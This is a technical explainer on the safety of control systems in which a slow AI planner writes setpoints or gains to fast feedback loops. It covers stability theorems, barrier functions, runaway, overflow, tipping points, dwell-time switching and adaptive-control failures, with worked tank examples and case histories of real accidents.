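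A slow limit would arise if the tank fed a large storage vessel. Let the vessel's temperature $x$ follow the tank's temperature $z$ with a time constant $T$ of 50 minutes, and let the vessel have a limit of 80 °C, so $B = 80 - x$. As in the stability theorem, the slow layer's rule must be smooth and the fast loop must settle reliably at every setpoint, here exponentially. But instead of a stable reduced system, this theorem requires a safe one. If the fast loop settled instantly, the slow layer's rule would have to satisfy

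$$\dot B \ge -aB + \eta$$

throughout the safe set, with a positive margin η. With $a = 4/T$ and $\eta = 2/T$, this condition limits the tank's setpoint $s$ to

$$s \le x + 4(80 - x) - 2.$$

When the vessel is at 75 °C, the setpoint may be up to 93 °C. When the vessel reaches 80 °C, the setpoint must be 78 °C or lower, so that the vessel cools. Below about 74 °C, the AI's ordinary 95 °C cap is the stricter limit.

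The proof first works out how much damage the fast loop's error can do. If $q$ is the tank's deviation from its setpoint, then

$$\dot B \ge -aB + \eta - K_1|q|,$$

where $K_1$ measures how strongly the fast error affects the slow limit. The error is harmless as long as $K_1|q|$ is no larger than η. For the vessel, $K_1$ is $1/T$, so the tank can be up to 2 degrees hotter than its setpoint.

The second step limits the error itself. If the setpoint follows this limit as the vessel warms, it falls by at most 0.02 degrees per second, and a tank with a 10-second time constant trails it by about 0.2 degrees. That uses a tenth of the margin. In general, the error that remains after the initial transient fits inside the margin if ε is below

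$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{b_1 b_3\,\eta}{b_2K_1K_3 + b_1K_2\,\eta}.$$

The constants $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ come from the fast loop's Lyapunov function and describe how reliably the loop settles. $K_2$ and $K_3$ measure how much the slow part's motion disturbs the fast loop. Without a margin, $\bar\varepsilon$ is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee, however large the timescale separation.

The last step deals with larger errors, such as those at start-up. Di Gregorio and colleagues build a composite certificate for both states,

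$$B_\varepsilon(x,z) = B(x) - \xi_\varepsilon(r),$$

where $r$ is the size of the fast error, scaled by its effect on $B$. The penalty $\xi_\varepsilon$ is zero while $r$ is at most η and grows beyond that. A vessel whose tank is tracking well can therefore use its whole range up to 80 °C, but one whose tank is far too hot has to start further from the limit. The set where $B_\varepsilon$ is at least zero is forward invariant. It grows as ε shrinks, because a faster loop removes a given error sooner, and in the limit it covers every state that satisfies the slow constraint.

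The idea was tested on two simulated robot arms. The first had two joints and had to swing through 180 degrees among five round obstacles. Its safety controller assumed that the motor currents settled instantly, but in the simulation they settled more slowly as the motor inductance, which served as ε, increased. In tests at ten values of ε from 0.001 to 0.035, the arm stayed within its limits at the smaller values and broke them at the larger ones.

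The second was a UR10e, a six-joint industrial arm, with four spheres placed close to its intended path. This time the fast part was an algorithm that kept refining the safe command while the arm moved. Across 19 settings of ε between 0.01 and 1, the arm again stayed within its safety limits only when the algorithm was fast enough. A safety filter therefore has to run quickly compared with the machine it protects, even if the planner above it is slow.

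de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, ask which of these conditions are necessary. For bounded safe sets with smooth edges, they prove that a reduced system's safe set extends to a safe set of the full system exactly when the full system is asymptotically stable to it. The proof requires no minimum tracking speed, but the resulting safe set can be very small. They also show that for some mechanical systems the geometry of the safe set rules out an extension entirely, however fast the tracking is.

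### Limits on the fast state

Many real limits apply to fast quantities, such as the tank's temperature, a motor's current or a robot's turning rate. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses one barrier function for the slow state, another for the fast state, and a filter that enforces both. The filter is adaptive because it estimates unknown constants in the plant during operation, and it keeps an extra margin for the possible estimation error.

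The two new requirements are that a single command must satisfy both barrier conditions at every moment, and that the value at which the fast state would settle under that command must lie within the fast limit. In the tank, the 95 °C cap keeps the settling temperature within the limit, but nothing enforces the fast barrier condition, which would slow the temperature's rise as it neared 100 °C.

Their bound on ε for the fast limit is

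$$\varepsilon_z^* = \frac{\gamma_z}{K_z M_x},$$

where $\gamma_z$ is the margin in the fast condition, $K_z$ measures how much the fast limit shifts with the slow state, and $M_x$ is the slow state's top speed. A fixed limit such as 100 °C doesn't shift, so $K_z$ is zero and this condition places no restriction on ε. The protection comes from a filter that acts directly on the fast state, which a filter running once every five minutes could not do.

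Krishnamurthy and Khorrami simulated a wheeled robot that had to avoid an obstacle without turning faster than 1.5 radians per second. Its turning actuator had a time constant of about 27 milliseconds, and the simulation updated the command every millisecond. With no filter, the robot violated both limits. With only the slow filter, it avoided the obstacle but turned too fast, and with both filters it stayed within both limits.

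The basic guarantee for the slow state's limit starts only after a short initial transient. It holds from the beginning if the fast state starts close to its settled value, or if the slow state starts far enough from its limit and ε is small enough.

### Planning with a known tracking error

Another approach is to calculate the fast loop's largest possible error in advance and make the planner keep that distance from every limit. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to linear systems. A slow planner steers a simple model of the machine, and a fast controller makes the real machine follow the model. If the machine and the model start in matching states, the distance between them never exceeds the largest input the planner may use multiplied by a constant that depends on the fast controller. The method shrinks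 the planner's permitted region by this maximum distance and reserves part of the actuators' range for tracking.

The test used a simulated robot in a maze whose narrowest corridor was 0.75 units wide. When the tracking controller ran at 2 cycles per second or more, the tracking error was at most 0.23 units. The planner had to keep that distance from both walls, which left it a strip 0.29 units wide in the narrowest corridor. At 1 cycle per second, the error bound rose to 0.83 units, more than the corridor's width, so no permitted path remained.

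The test run used a planner running at 1 cycle per second and a tracking controller running at 2. This ratio is far below the usual rules of thumb, but the guarantee still holds because it depends on the calculated error. A faster tracking controller reduced the error but also restricted the planner to weaker inputs, partly because the design optimised only for accuracy.

The guarantee assumes no disturbances, and it covers the robot's position limits only at the moments when the planner acts. The tracking bound still holds at the controller's steps in between, but the planned path could leave the safe area there by cutting across a corner. In simulation, the robot stayed in the safe area throughout.

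*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) handles nonlinear machines and bounded disturbances such as wind. It calculates the tracking error bound from a pursuit game in which the planner's simple model flees, the real machine chases it, and the wind pushes in the worst direction. The bound is the largest distance the fleeing model can force between itself and the machine. Because the game assumes the worst-case planner, the bound holds for any path the planning model can produce.

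The planner then has to avoid obstacles enlarged by this distance. If the planning model can outrun the machine, the bound grows with time and the guarantee holds only for a limited period. A designer can usually prevent this by giving the planning model a lower speed or turning rate.

### What a learned planner has to satisfy

The results divide the work differently between the planner and the fast loop.

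| Result | What the planner must do | What holds whatever the planner asks |
|---|---|---|
| Di Gregorio and colleagues | Satisfy the slow barrier condition with margin η everywhere in the safe set, using a smooth, fixed rule | The fast loop settles if the slow state and any permitted command stay constant |
| Krishnamurthy and Khorrami | Keep all states in a bounded region; commands must change at a limited rate | The filter enforces both limits whenever a suitable command exists |
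| Stamouli and colleagues | Keep the plan and its inputs within tightened limits | The machine stays within the calculated distance of the plan, for permitted inputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Avoid the enlarged obstacles | The machine stays within the calculated distance of any path the planning model can follow |

Training does not guarantee that a language model will meet any of the conditions in the middle column. A fixed program can enforce some of them. For example, it can use simple geometry to check whether a path crosses an enlarged obstacle, provided the sensors have detected the obstacle. A safety filter can replace an AI's command with one that satisfies the barrier condition. The theorem then applies to the AI and the filter together, but only if their combined rule is smooth, and the filter can let through a sudden change in the AI's command.

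The AI also holds each command for some time, while Di Gregorio and colleagues assume a rule that responds continuously. Suppose the vessel is at 75 °C and the AI chooses the highest permitted setpoint, 93 °C. After five minutes the vessel has reached 76.7 °C, and the AI has to choose a lower setpoint. Slowing the AI to one command every half hour would let the vessel reach 83.1 °C before the next command, three degrees above its limit.

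An engineer can check each plan before the machine follows it, without certifying the planner itself. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) does this for planners based on generative models, including a diffusion model that plans paths for a quadcopter. The method trains a small neural network to track the large planner's plans. For each plan, it calculates a region that contains every position the machine could reach while following that plan. If the region touches no obstacle, the plan is safe.

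The small network in that design sits in the fast loop. Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, also train a neural network as the tracking controller, together with a bound on its error. A solver then searches for combinations of error, planner input and disturbance that would break the bound. They add any it finds to the training data and train again. When the solver finds none, the bound holds throughout the search region, up to the solver's numerical precision. A language model is far too large for such a search, and its inputs are text instead of a few bounded numbers. A small network in the fast loop can therefore have a stronger guarantee than a language model in the slow one.

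## How can small slow changes add up to a fast failure?

Small setpoint changes can add up to a fast failure when each one uses part of a limited reserve or moves the plant closer to a point from which it can't recover. Before the failure, the fast loop may track every command accurately, so its tracking error doesn't reveal the problem. This can happen even if the AI has no authority over gains or modes and every setpoint is within its permitted range. The stability theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem's assumptions have to hold everywhere the plant goes, and a long series of small changes can take the plant somewhere they don't all hold.

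### Hidden loss of reserve

Suppose the tank now holds a reaction that releases heat, so the fixed controller adjusts a cooling valve instead of a heater. A hotter reaction runs faster and releases more heat. In this tank, the valve has to open 4 percentage points further for each 1 K rise. At 60 °C it is open to 60% of its full travel.

To speed up production, the AI raises the setpoint by 1 K nine times. After 45 minutes the tank is at 69 °C and the valve is 96% open, but the temperature has followed each change as well as it did at the start. Then the cooling water gets warmer, and the valve has to open another 10 percentage points to hold the temperature. That would take it to 106%, which is impossible, so the tank starts to heat up. If the tank had still been at 60 °C, the valve would have opened to only 70% and nobody would have noticed.

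It stops at 100%, six points short. Suppose each missing point heats the tank by 0.0025 K per second. Every further kelvin adds 4 points to the shortfall, so the rise above 69 °C, $u$, follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 0.0025\,(6 + 4u), \qquad u(t) = 1.5\,(e^{t/100} - 1),$$

with $t$ in seconds. The temperature rises by only 1.2 K in the first minute but by 13.6 K in the fifth, and it crosses the 100 °C limit eight seconds later. This is thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up a reaction and the faster reaction releases more heat. A lower setpoint can't stop it, because the valve is already fully open. If the cooling water returns to normal within 51 seconds, the tank recovers. After that the tank is above 70 °C, the highest temperature that a fully open valve can hold, and the runaway continues even with normal cooling water.

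The stability theorem requires the fast loop to settle at every permitted setpoint. The AI's cap still permits setpoints up to 95 °C, but this tank has no steady state above 70 °C, or above 67.5 °C with the warmer water. The loop also has no feedback once the valve is fully open. Johansson explains in a control lecture at KTH in Stockholm that a saturated actuator leaves the system running in open loop, which is particularly serious if the plant is unstable.

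Stein (2003) points out in *Respect the Unstable* that a controller with limited power can stabilise an unstable plant only if commands and disturbances aren't too large, so designers have to limit what operators can command. Stein simulated the controller of the X-29, an unstable experimental aircraft, with a limit on how fast its control surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft responded normally to small commands, but once the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, a slightly larger command made it diverge.

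Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the same way. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction. On the night of the accident, the automatic controls held the power steady at 200 megawatts. But too much feedwater had suppressed the steam, and the power stayed up only because the control rods were almost all the way out. Only six to eight remained in the core, although the rules required at least 30. When the steam returned, the controller drove in every rod bank it had at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. The power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rating. Operators had also disabled automatic shutdown circuits that, in Stein's view, would still have had time to save the plant.

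A good fast loop can hide that it is running out of reserve, even from a person who is watching closely. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust on its outer right engine at 41,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the autopilot kept the wings almost level by turning the control wheel left, at first by 6 to 10 degrees and eventually by 22.9. Over nearly three minutes, the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed and didn't look at the wheel. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder and eventually could not hold the wings level. By the time the captain switched it off, the aircraft had rolled past 45 degrees, and it fell to 9,500 feet before he regained stable flight. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked"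 the approaching loss of control.

In the tank, the valve corresponds to the control wheel. Its position moves by 4 points with the AI's first command and shows the loss of reserve 45 minutes before the temperature does. To use this signal, an engineer has to know how much cooling the worst disturbance will need, and companies have got this wrong. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, found that a runaway reaction caused the 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida, and that the runaway probably resulted from an inadequate cooling system (CSB, 2009). Another runaway killed two workers at a caramel-colouring plant in Kentucky in 2024, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026). Tests described in the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Second Update* showed that the reactor's contents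 could run away even within its normal operating limits, so a cap that kept setpoints inside those limits would not have ruled out a runaway.

### Accumulation

A plant can also fail with plenty of actuator power left, because something is slowly filling up or running out. Suppose the tank has one flow controller on its inlet and another on its outlet, and the AI writes a setpoint for each. It asks for 51 litres per minute in and 50 out. Both flows are well within their permitted ranges, and both controllers hold them exactly. The volume in the tank is

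$$V(t) = V_0 + \int_0^t (F_{\text{in}} - F_{\text{out}})\,dt,$$

so it grows by 1 litre per minute. If the tank has 600 litres of free space, it overflows after ten hours and 120 commands.

Two flows can differ even when their setpoints are equal, because flow meters have errors. At 50 litres per minute, a meter with a 1% error is off by half a litre per minute. If the inlet meter reads low and the outlet meter reads high, the true flows differ by 1 litre per minute while both controllers report 50. A gate that compared the two setpoints would not detect this difference.

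This example violates the assumption that the reduced system is stable. A tank with 100 litres too many doesn't lose them on its own, so the slow part's damping constant α₁ is zero, and so is ε\*. Making the AI slower doesn't help, because with one command every five hours the tank would still overflow after ten hours, and the AI would have had only two chances to notice.

Someone watching only the flow controllers would never see an error. But a level sensor that can detect a change of 20 litres shows the trend after 20 minutes, with more than nine and a half hours left.

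That assumes the sensor works over the whole range. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, operators pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for nearly three hours while none left it. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) explains that the level transmitter covered only the bottom of the tower. When the liquid stood at 158 feet, the transmitter showed 7.9 feet and falling. The control system displayed the inflow and outflow on separate screens and didn't calculate the difference. Operators began to open the outlet valve about half an hour before the tower overflowed. Liquid started to leave about 15 minutes later, and the outflow soon exceeded the inflow. But the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding as it heated, and the hot product leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. This imbalance was far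 larger than the tank's, and people caused it, but the accident shows that correcting the flows may not be enough once the margin is gone.

A gate that simulates each command catches an overflow only if it looks far enough ahead. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) uses a 30-minute forecast, which would show the tank using 30 of its 600 litres. A six-hour forecast would show 360, still short of an overflow. Alhazmi used a six-hour forecast, and moves that each passed it still led to shutdowns over 10 to 22 hours. Limiting the size of each command doesn't limit the total either. This weakness contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

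### Slow passage through a tipping point

Small changes can also eliminate the steady state at which the plant has been operating. Suppose a reactor has no temperature controller of its own, and a fast loop holds its cooling water at a setpoint that the AI chooses. The cooling matches the heat of the reaction at two reactor temperatures. The reactor settles at the lower one and returns to it after a disturbance, but if it gets above the higher one it runs away. As the cooling water gets warmer, the two temperatures move closer together until, at a setpoint called a tipping point, they merge and disappear.

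Close to the merger, and in suitable units, the reactor follows

$$\dot x = \mu + x^2,$$

where $x$ is its temperature and $\mu$ the water setpoint, both measured from the tipping point. For negative $\mu$ there is a stable state at $-\sqrt{-\mu}$ and an unstable one at $+\sqrt{-\mu}$. A small deviation $u$ from the stable state follows $\dot u \approx -2\sqrt{-\mu}\;u$, so the recovery rate is $2\sqrt{-\mu}$. As $\mu$ rises from −1 to −0.01, this rate falls from 2 to 0.2.

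The time left before the tipping point is shrinking too. If the AI raises $\mu$ at a steady rate ε, that time is $-\mu/\varepsilon$, and the recovery time divided by the time left is

$$\frac{1/(2\sqrt{-\mu})}{-\mu/\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon}{2(-\mu)^{3/2}}.$$

With ε = 0.001, this ratio is 0.0005 at $\mu = -1$ and 0.5 at $\mu = -0.01$. The timescales are a thousand times less well separated at the second value, even though the AI has not sped up. The theorem assumes a minimum settling strength, α₂, that applies at every setpoint. No such minimum exists over a range that reaches the tipping point, and beyond that point the system has nothing to settle to.

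The reactor runs away shortly after $\mu$ crosses zero. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) shows that $\mu$ passes zero by an amount of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ before the jump, and *Slow Passage through a Saddle-Node Bifurcation in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that such delays occur in real systems. For the equation above, the escape comes at $\mu \approx 2.34\,\varepsilon^{2/3}$. With ε = 0.001, $x$ takes about 1,010 units of time to rise from −1 to 0, and then goes to infinity in the next 13. The reactor therefore looks healthy for a short while at a setpoint it can't hold. Someone who realised this could still save it by lowering the setpoint quickly, but the water loop would show no sign of trouble, since it tracks its setpoint throughout.

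### Critical slowing down as a warning

The slower recovery is a warning sign, known as critical slowing down. Small random disturbances hit every plant, and a plant that recovers slowly fluctuates more widely and for longer. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) quantifies both effects for the equation above. The variance of $x$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\mu}$, so it grows tenfold as $\mu$ goes from −1 to −0.01. Over the same range, the correlation between readings one unit of time apart, $e^{-2\sqrt{-\mu}}$, rises from 0.14 to 0.82.

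Researchers have begun to apply this to control systems. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) simulates a mass on a spring with a lagging actuator and shows that the correlation approaches 1 as the controlled system nears instability. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) proposes the same correlation and the standard deviation as indicators for drones. A good controller suppresses fluctuations in the variable it controls, so that variable may give little warning. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026) recommends monitoring the controller's output or the actuator instead.

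The warning can arrive very late if the measured signal contains other noise. Suppose that at $\mu = -1$ unrelated noise contributes ten times as much variance as the reactor does. By $\mu = -0.01$ the reactor's variance has grown tenfold, but the total has grown by only 82%. An alarm set for a 50% increase would sound at $\mu = -0.44$ with a clean signal but only at $\mu = -0.024$ with the noisy one. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ that is 24 units of time before the tipping point instead of 444. By then the reactor needs about 3 units to recover from each disturbance, which leaves hardly enough time to collect the independent fluctuations needed to measure a variance. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal doesn't show that a system is safe.

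A slower AI does help here by allowing more warning. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports experiments on a thermoacoustic system, in which heat and sound can reinforce each other until strong oscillations begin. The warning time shrank as the experimenters changed the control parameter faster, falling as an inverse power of the speed.

The classical indicators have a discouraging record outside the laboratory. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reviews the field and finds that they often fail to give reliable forecasts. A beehive is a natural example of a fast loop because bees regulate its temperature. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slowing in this loop was no practical help in predicting colony collapse.

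Not all failures involve a slowdown in recovery, either. With its valve at 96%, the reacting tank recovers from a small enough disturbance as quickly as it did at 60%, and the overfilling tank's flow controllers work normally until it overflows. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) argues that how fast a system recovers is different from how close it is to escaping, and recommends combining several indicators. Valve position and level would be better indicators here than recovery speed.

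### Changing the setpoint too quickly

A plant can also fail when every setpoint has a stable state and none of those states is weak. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-dependent tipping, because the cause is how fast an input changes and not the value it reaches. Their simplest example is

$$\dot x = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is now a positive constant and $\lambda$ is the input that the slow layer changes. For any fixed $\lambda$ there is a stable state at $x = -\lambda - \sqrt\mu$, with the same recovery rate, $2\sqrt\mu$, every time. An unstable state lies $2\sqrt\mu$ above it.

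If $\lambda$ rises at a steady rate $r$, the stable state moves and $x$ has to follow. Writing $y = x + \lambda$ gives

$$\dot y = y^2 - \mu + r.$$

This has a resting point only if $r$ is no greater than $\mu$. Take $\mu = 1$. At $r = 0.9$, $x$ follows the moving state at a distance of 0.68. At $r = 1.1$, it falls further behind and goes to infinity after about 9 units of time. The critical rate is lower if the plant is already disturbed. It falls from 1 to 0.75 if the plant starts at $y = 0.5$, halfway between the midpoint of the two states and the unstable one.

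An AI that writes setpoints changes $\lambda$ in jumps rather than smoothly. Each jump moves $x$ closer to the unstable state, and the plant has to recover before the next one. Solving the equation between jumps, again with $\mu = 1$, shows that repeated jumps of size $\delta$ in the same direction must be at least $2\,\text{artanh}(\delta/2)$ apart in time.

| Size of each jump | Minimum wait between jumps | Highest average speed |
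|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.9 | 3.66 | 0.52 |
| 2.0 or more | No wait is long enough | None |

A jump of 0.5 in the AI's setting is harmless on its own, but a series of them less than 0.51 time units apart causes a loss of control of the plant. A single jump of more than 2 does so immediately, even if the AI has done nothing for a week. Three jumps of 1, with time to settle after each, safely reach the same final setting as a single jump of 3, which causes a failure.

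A steady drift that is too fast breaks the theorem's condition that ε stay below ε\*, and a large jump breaks its assumption that the slow variables move continuously. Engineers who tested the plant one setpoint at a time would miss both problems, because the plant settles reliably at each setpoint.

A faster inner loop doesn't always help either. Ashwin and colleagues give an example with a fast variable $x_1$ and a slower one $x_2$:

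$$\varepsilon\dot x_1 = x_2 + \lambda + x_1(x_1-1), \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1.$$

When $\lambda$ is fixed, the system settles at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -\lambda$. If $\lambda$ rises at rate $r$, $x_2$ has to fall at the same rate to keep up, which the second equation allows only if $x_1 = r$. But $x_1$, the fast variable, is stable only below ½, so the system can't keep up if $\lambda$ rises faster than ½. In their simulation with ε = 0.01, it kept up at a rate of 0.4 but not at 0.6. For small ε, the limit of ½ doesn't depend on ε. The input has to be slow compared with $x_2$ as well as $x_1$, so the system needs three separate timescales. An AI that acts every five minutes is slow compared with the tank's 10-second loop but fast compared with the storage vessel the tank feeds, which has a time constant of 50 minutes.

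During a drift, the measured value falls further behind the value at which it should settle. This lag is the most direct early signal, but a simple estimate can understate it. For the case with $r = 0.9$, dividing the drift rate by the recovery rate gives a lag of 0.45, but the true lag is 0.68 because the pull back towards the stable state weakens with distance. The difference between a safe rate and an unsafe one can also be very small. In a simple climate model that Ashwin and colleagues tested, the temperature returned to its stable state when the rate parameter was 0.18 per year and escaped at 0.19.

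Critical slowing down may not appear before this kind of failure, since no stable state becomes weaker. Ashwin and colleagues still expect it to work as a warning sign for steady drifts like the one above, where the recovery rate relative to the moving state is $2\sqrt{\mu - r}$ and falls from 2 to 0.63 as the drift speeds up from 0 to 0.9. An operator could detect this decline if the AI sped up gradually, but there would be no trend to detect before a single oversized jump.

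## What if the slow component can change gains or switch modes?

A slow component that can change gains or switch modes can make the fast loop unstable with a single command, however rarely it acts. Keeping it slow prevents the instability that rapid switching between individually stable controllers can cause, but it doesn't help if the component selects an unstable controller.

A new setpoint only moves the point $h(x)$ where the fast loop comes to rest. Gains and modes are part of the function $g$, which describes how the loop responds to errors. If θ stands for the current gains and mode, the boundary-layer system becomes

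$$\frac{dq}{d\sigma} = g_\theta(x,\, q + h_\theta(x)).$$

Each new θ produces a different fast system, with its own settling strength α₂. For some values of θ there is no positive α₂, and the fast loop doesn't settle.

### One retuning a day

The tank with two lags of $T$ = 10 seconds was stable under a slow integrator with a gain $k$ below $2/T$. Here, that integrator is instead the fast controller, which adjusts the heater, and the AI chooses $k$ once a day.

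At $k = 0.5/T$, disturbances die away with a time constant of 46 seconds. The AI then raises $k$ to $2.5/T$, perhaps because the response looked sluggish. The temperature begins to swing with a period of about 58 seconds, and the swings double every two and a half minutes. A swing of 0.1 K grows to 5 K in 14 minutes, enough to take a tank held at 95 °C past its 100 °C limit. The AI's next command is more than 23 hours away. The interval between its commands is 8,640 times the tank's lag, far above the ratio of 10 in Skogestad's rule of thumb.

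A gain can also be too low. In the tank with the heat-releasing reaction, suppose each extra kelvin requires the cooling valve to open by 4 more percentage points, but a proportional controller opens it by only 3. Each kelvin of error then leaves the valve one point short, which heats the tank by 0.0025 K per second, so the error grows by a factor of $e$ every 400 seconds. An AI that lowered the gain to reduce wear on the valve could therefore cause a runaway with plenty of cooling still available.

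Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe the general case, in which a language model occasionally writes a set of parameters, which can include setpoints, gains and mode numbers, and the fast controller uses them until the next call. They treat a wrong answer as a disturbance of limited size. If the fast loop tolerates such disturbances, the plant should stay within a distance of its target that grows with the model's error. Du and Chan offer this as a design template because nobody has proved it in general, and they call the lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

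The template suits setpoints better than gains. A setpoint that is wrong by 1 K shifts the target by 1 K, whatever the tank's temperature. A gain that is wrong by $\Delta k$ changes the controller's correction by $\Delta k$ times the current temperature error, so the disturbance grows as the tank moves away from its target. In the retuned tank, the AI changed $k$ by only 0.2 per second, but the temperature swings grew until the heater reached its limits.

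### Switching between stable controllers

Switching can cause instability even when every available controller is stable. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are two deviations from the desired state, and the AI can choose between two controllers:

$$\text{A:}\quad \dot x = -0.25x + \sqrt{10}\,y, \qquad \dot y = -0.25y - x/\sqrt{10}$$

$$\text{B:}\quad \dot x = -0.25x + y/\sqrt{10}, \qquad \dot y = -0.25y - \sqrt{10}\,x$$

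Under either controller alone, the state spirals in to zero. The spiral is stretched in the $x$ direction for A and in the $y$ direction for B. If the state starts at $x = 0$, $y = 1$ and A runs for 1.57 seconds, a quarter of a turn, damping removes about a third of the motion, but the stretch still carries the state out to $x = 2.1$. Another quarter turn under B takes it to $y = -4.6$. After ten quarter turns alternating between A and B, which take less than 16 seconds, the deviation is almost 2,000 times its original size. Either controller alone would have reduced it by more than 90% in that time.

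To find out how much waiting prevents this, take a Lyapunov function for each controller, $V_A = x^2 + 10y^2$ and $V_B = 10x^2 + y^2$. Each decays at a rate $r$ of 0.5 per second while its own controller is active. At a switch, the other function takes over, and its value can be up to 10 times higher. This is the jump factor, μ. After $N$ switches in time $t$,

$$V(t) \le \mu^N e^{-rt}\, V(0).$$

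Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, limit the number of switches in any period of length $t$ by

$$N \le N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau_D},$$

where $\tau_D$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ allows for occasional bursts of switching. In 1999 they proved that any family of stable linear systems whose parameters lie in a closed, bounded set remains stable if $\tau_D$ is long enough, whatever $N_0$ is. They extended this to nonlinear systems that have suitable Lyapunov functions. The theorem only states that a long enough $\tau_D$ exists, but putting the limit on $N$ into the bound on $V$ gives a value:

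$$\tau_D > \frac{\ln\mu}{r} = \frac{\ln 10}{0.5} \approx 4.6 \text{ seconds}.$$

In this example the bound is close to the true limit. With a switch every 4.71 seconds, or three quarters of a turn, the deviation shrinks by only about 3% per switch.

An AI that acts every five minutes meets this condition 65 times over, so here its slowness does protect the plant, provided that all the controllers are stable and bring the plant to the same resting point. The theorem still permits large temporary deviations, since a burst of three switches could multiply $V$ by up to 1,000 and the deviation by about 32. An engineer who has calculated a safe fixed interval also can't treat it as a safe average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which an interval is long enough when fixed but too short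 as an average.

Hespanha and Morse point out that a compulsory wait can even be harmful, because the supervisor must leave each controller in place for the full interval, and a nonlinear plant under the wrong controller may diverge before the interval ends. They propose switching only when another controller's performance score is better by a fixed factor, which keeps switching slow on average without a timer.

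### What happened to adaptive control

Engineers have long used slow components to retune fast loops. An adaptive controller compares the plant's behaviour with the desired behaviour and gradually adjusts its own gains. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable, provided the designer knew the basic structure of the plant, including how many lags separate its input from its output.

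Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what happens when that assumption fails. In the simplest case, the algorithms adjust a gain according to

$$\dot k = \gamma\, w\, e,$$

where $e$ is the tracking error, $w$ is a signal from the loop and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If $w$ and $e$ oscillate in step, their product is positive on average, so $k$ keeps rising. It eventually gets high enough to excite fast dynamics that the designer left out of the model, and the loop becomes unstable. An oscillating command can cause this at certain frequencies, and a persistent disturbance can cause it at any frequency, even if it is only a constant offset. Every real plant has both unmodelled dynamics and disturbances, so Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use these algorithms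 with confidence.

Suppose the tank's gain adapts this way with γ = 10⁻⁵, and a vibration keeps $w$ swinging by 1 K and $e$ by 0.1 K. Their product averages 0.05, so $k$ climbs from 0.05 to the stability limit of 0.2 per second in three and a half days. If the gain adapted ten times more slowly, $k$ would still reach the limit, in five weeks. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe such slow drift as a new kind of instability that doesn't occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

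*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) analyses a failure that comes and goes. Suppose the tank's controller estimates two numbers, the strength of the heater and the rate of heat loss. While the temperature is constant, the controller can learn only their ratio from the data. Both estimates can drift down to a quarter of their true values, and the controller will still predict the temperature correctly. If it sets $k$ in inverse proportion to the estimated heater strength, this drift raises $k$ fourfold, from 0.05 to the limit of 0.2.

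If the estimates drift a little further, the tank starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, so the estimates return to their true values and the oscillation stops. Then the drift begins again. Espana and Praly (1993) summarise Anderson's explanation of these bursts as too little variation in the reference signal. A plant that runs steadily at one setpoint is therefore at more risk than one whose setpoint changes often. A test that ends before the first burst won't reveal the problem.

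Adaptive control was also involved in a fatal accident. One of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, that X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. By the usual account, the aircraft came out of a spin, but an oscillation then kept the MH-96 from lowering its pitch gain as the aircraft fell into denser air. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the circumstances with a full flight simulation and a detailed model of the MH-96. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that electrical and instrument failures also affected the aircraft and the pilot's decisions, and that the design of the displays contributed. The accident is therefore weaker evidence against adaptive gains than the mathematical counterexamples.

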